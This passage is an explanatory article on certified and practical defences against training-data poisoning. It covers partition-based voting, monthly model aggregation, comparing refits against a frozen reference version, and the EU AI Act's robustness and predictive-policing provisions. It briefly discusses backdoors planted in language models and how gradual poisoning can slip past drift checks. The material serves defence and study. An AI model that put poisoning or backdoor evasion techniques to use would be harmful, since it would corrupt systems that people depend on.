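Later methods come with stronger claims. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that a 2019 training method by Diakonikolas and colleagues provably comes close to the model that clean data would have given, under assumptions about how the clean data are distributed. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) cites a filter called ASSET, described in its title as robustly detecting backdoored data in many kinds of deep learning. Wang and Feizi also note that the defences they know of may tolerate poison in no more than about 0.1% of the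 data. A filter's success rate means little unless it was tested against an attacker who knows the filter, since all five of the older filters looked good until Koh and colleagues designed attacks for them.

### Fifty-one models and a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the model's answer for a given input, even if the poisoned examples look normal.

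Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Suppose 51 models vote 31 to 20 that an email is good. An inserted example enters only one part, so at worst it makes one model change sides, which narrows the gap by two. After five inserted examples the vote is at least 26 to 25, and the email is still good. A sixth could reverse the result. In general, apart from a small adjustment for ties, the number of insertions or deletions that a prediction withstands is

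(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

For the proof to work, one example must never affect two parts, so Levine and Feizi assigned each example to a part by a fixed calculation on its content. For images, they added up the pixel values, divided the sum by the number of models and used the remainder to choose the part. They also removed all randomness from training, so that the same part always produces the same model. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

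The drawback is that each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote still classified at least half of the test images correctly.

| Task | Number of models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
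| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

Using more models can widen the voting margin, but only if each model still learns its task. For digits, 20 images per model are enough for a useful vote. For photographs, 250 models with 200 images each disagree so often that both accuracy and the guarantee get worse. Nine changes among 50,000 photographs is 0.018%, far below the share that attackers control in most experiments.

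The guarantee is much stronger if the defender can trust the images and distrusts only their labels. All the models can then train on every image without its label, and only the labels are divided among them. With 1,000 models, the vote classified 89.02% of the photographs correctly, and for half of the photographs the correct result was guaranteed even if an attacker changed 392 labels. This version would suit a company that collects its own photographs but pays strangers to label them.

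The method would be hard to use for the robbery formula. Splitting two years of weekly records among 51 models would leave each with about two weeks, too few to determine three parameters. Five models would have about 21 weeks each. If the analyst assigned weeks by date and all five models agreed that no patrols were necessary, two weeks of false tips in the training data could affect at most two models and so could not reverse the vote. False tips could still change the prediction through this week's input, because the guarantee covers poisoning but not evasion.

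*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that aggregation defences do protect against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. But to withstand the 250 documents used to plant backdoors in language models, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, so a developer would have to train at least 500 language models, each on a small part of the text.

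*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several models in a planned arrangement. Voting methods may not have much room left to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both voting methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when they use the most data-efficient learner. A constant factor can still be large in practice, but the result suggests looking for learners that need fewer examples rather than better ways to count votes.

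### Counting months instead of examples

A guarantee against nine examples is worth little if the attacker can post thousands. Wang and Feizi therefore limit the attacker's time instead. They assume that she can add or remove as many examples as she likes but cannot backdate them. Two numbers describe her attack, here in months:

earliness = last month of data collection − month of her first example + 1

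duration = month of her last example − month of her first example + 1

If she is active from March to May and the developer collects data until August, the earliness is 6 and the duration is 3.

One defence trains a new model every month on recent data, keeps the old ones and predicts by a vote among the latest. Suppose 24 models, each trained on a single month of data, all make the same prediction. An attack that began eleven months ago can have corrupted at most eleven of them, so the other 13 are still a majority for that prediction, even if the attacker wrote all the data for those eleven months.

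Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories such as politics and travel. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of the predictions provably withstood attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The second limit is lower because an attacker with limited time can still choose which months to corrupt.

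The method needs little extra training, since a developer who updates every month would train a new model anyway. All 24 models have to run on every headline, but in the experiment they shared the large network that turns a headline into numbers, so only a small final step ran 24 times.

The loss of accuracy was also mild on average, but results varied widely by subject. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.09% of all headlines correctly, compared with 53.15% for one trained on the latest twelve months. Training on twelve months instead of one reduced accuracy for world news from 59.00% to 25.56%, but raised it for travel from 52.30% to 62.26%. A vote among old models differs from one model trained on old data, but it probably has similar trouble with subjects that change quickly. The vote delays the response to real changes in the same way as it delays attacks, because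 when only new models get the answer right, 13 monthly models have to learn the change before they can outvote the other 11.

It also gives no protection against an attacker willing to work for two years. The duration guarantee holds only if the data are clean once the attacker stops, which is not true of the patrol loop. Eight false reports in one week could lead officers to produce distorted records for months, and those records would enter successive monthly models.

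### Holding back a new version

A department that refits its formula every month can run the new formula beside the old one for four Mondays while using only the old one to assign patrols. It can also wait a month before training on a week's data, which gives officers time to find out that a reported robbery never happened. Waiting makes the parameters a little older, but the inputs stay fresh because the current formula can still use last week's tips. For the same reason, the delay does nothing against evasion.

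The analyst also has to decide which older version to compare the new one with. Suppose an attacker lowers c, the weight of tips, by 10% a month, and the analyst investigates any refit that changes the forecast for a week with 60 tips by more than 1. If she compares each refit with the previous month's, the change is never more than 0.6, so she never investigates. If she compares it with a formula that she froze before the attack, the change reaches 1.14 after two months, so she investigates. She can use the frozen formula for this comparison even if its forecasts are no longer good enough to use.

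The choice of test weeks matters too. If c has fallen from 0.1 to 0.02, the forecast differs by 1.6 for a normal week with 20 tips, but by 4.8 for a week with 60. The analyst should therefore make up some unusual weeks instead of relying on recent ones. She will still miss a backdoor if none of her invented weeks contains the trigger.

Drift may also cause a large difference. After years of real change, every refit will differ from the frozen formula, and the analyst will have to choose a new reference. If that reference is already poisoned, the poison will look normal in later comparisons.

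Rollback, which means putting an earlier version back into use, is fast if the department has kept one. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. But the false data stay on file, and the model will learn from them again at the next refit unless somebody finds and removes them. Wang and Feizi point to research on tracing a model's error to the poisoned examples that caused it. They suggest that poisoning might hardly be worthwhile if an attack took many months to succeed and the operator could reverse it soon afterwards.

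Any crimes that officers found because of a false forecast also stay in the data after the formula is restored, so the department would still have to discount what patrols find.

### What European law will require

The EU AI Act will make some of these defences a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text of the requirements on robustness and security.

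Under paragraph 4, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Under paragraph 5, the systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and evasion.

Article 15 does not specify how much poisoning a system must withstand. Developers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. A certificate from a voting method could quantify robustness, but the article does not require one.

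Paragraph 4 mentions feedback loops only for systems that keep learning. The frozen robbery formula is vulnerable to the same loops, but only the general duty of resilience would apply to it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops under robustness without an adversary, as a cause of shifts in the data. Someone who deliberately starts such a loop with false reports would seem to fall under paragraph 5 as well. That paragraph would be harder to apply to the New York police commanders who talked victims out of filing complaints, because they were neither third parties nor, in the ordinary sense, unauthorised.

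None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (December 2026) still gives the same dates.

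A system in use before the new date comes under these rules only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. A routine refit changes the parameters but probably not the design, so an adaptive model might stay exempt for years even as refitting greatly changed what it had learned. The exemption is more limited for police systems, because the original Act required systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. It is unclear whether a forecast of robberies per district counts as high-risk, since the uses listed for law enforcement mostly concern individual people.

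### Forecasts about named people

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover all crime forecasting. The robbery formula makes no predictions about particular people, so the ban shouldn't affect it.

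The law firm Stevens & Bolton describes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity. It also lists example traits from the Commission's guidelines, including nationality, place of residence and level of debt. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A score based only on such traits would be illegal. Chicago's list is a harder case because it also used arrest records, and a court would have to decide whether those count as objective facts or as more profiling.

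The amending law added two bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, but they concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The ban on predicting individual crimes is still largely untested. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.
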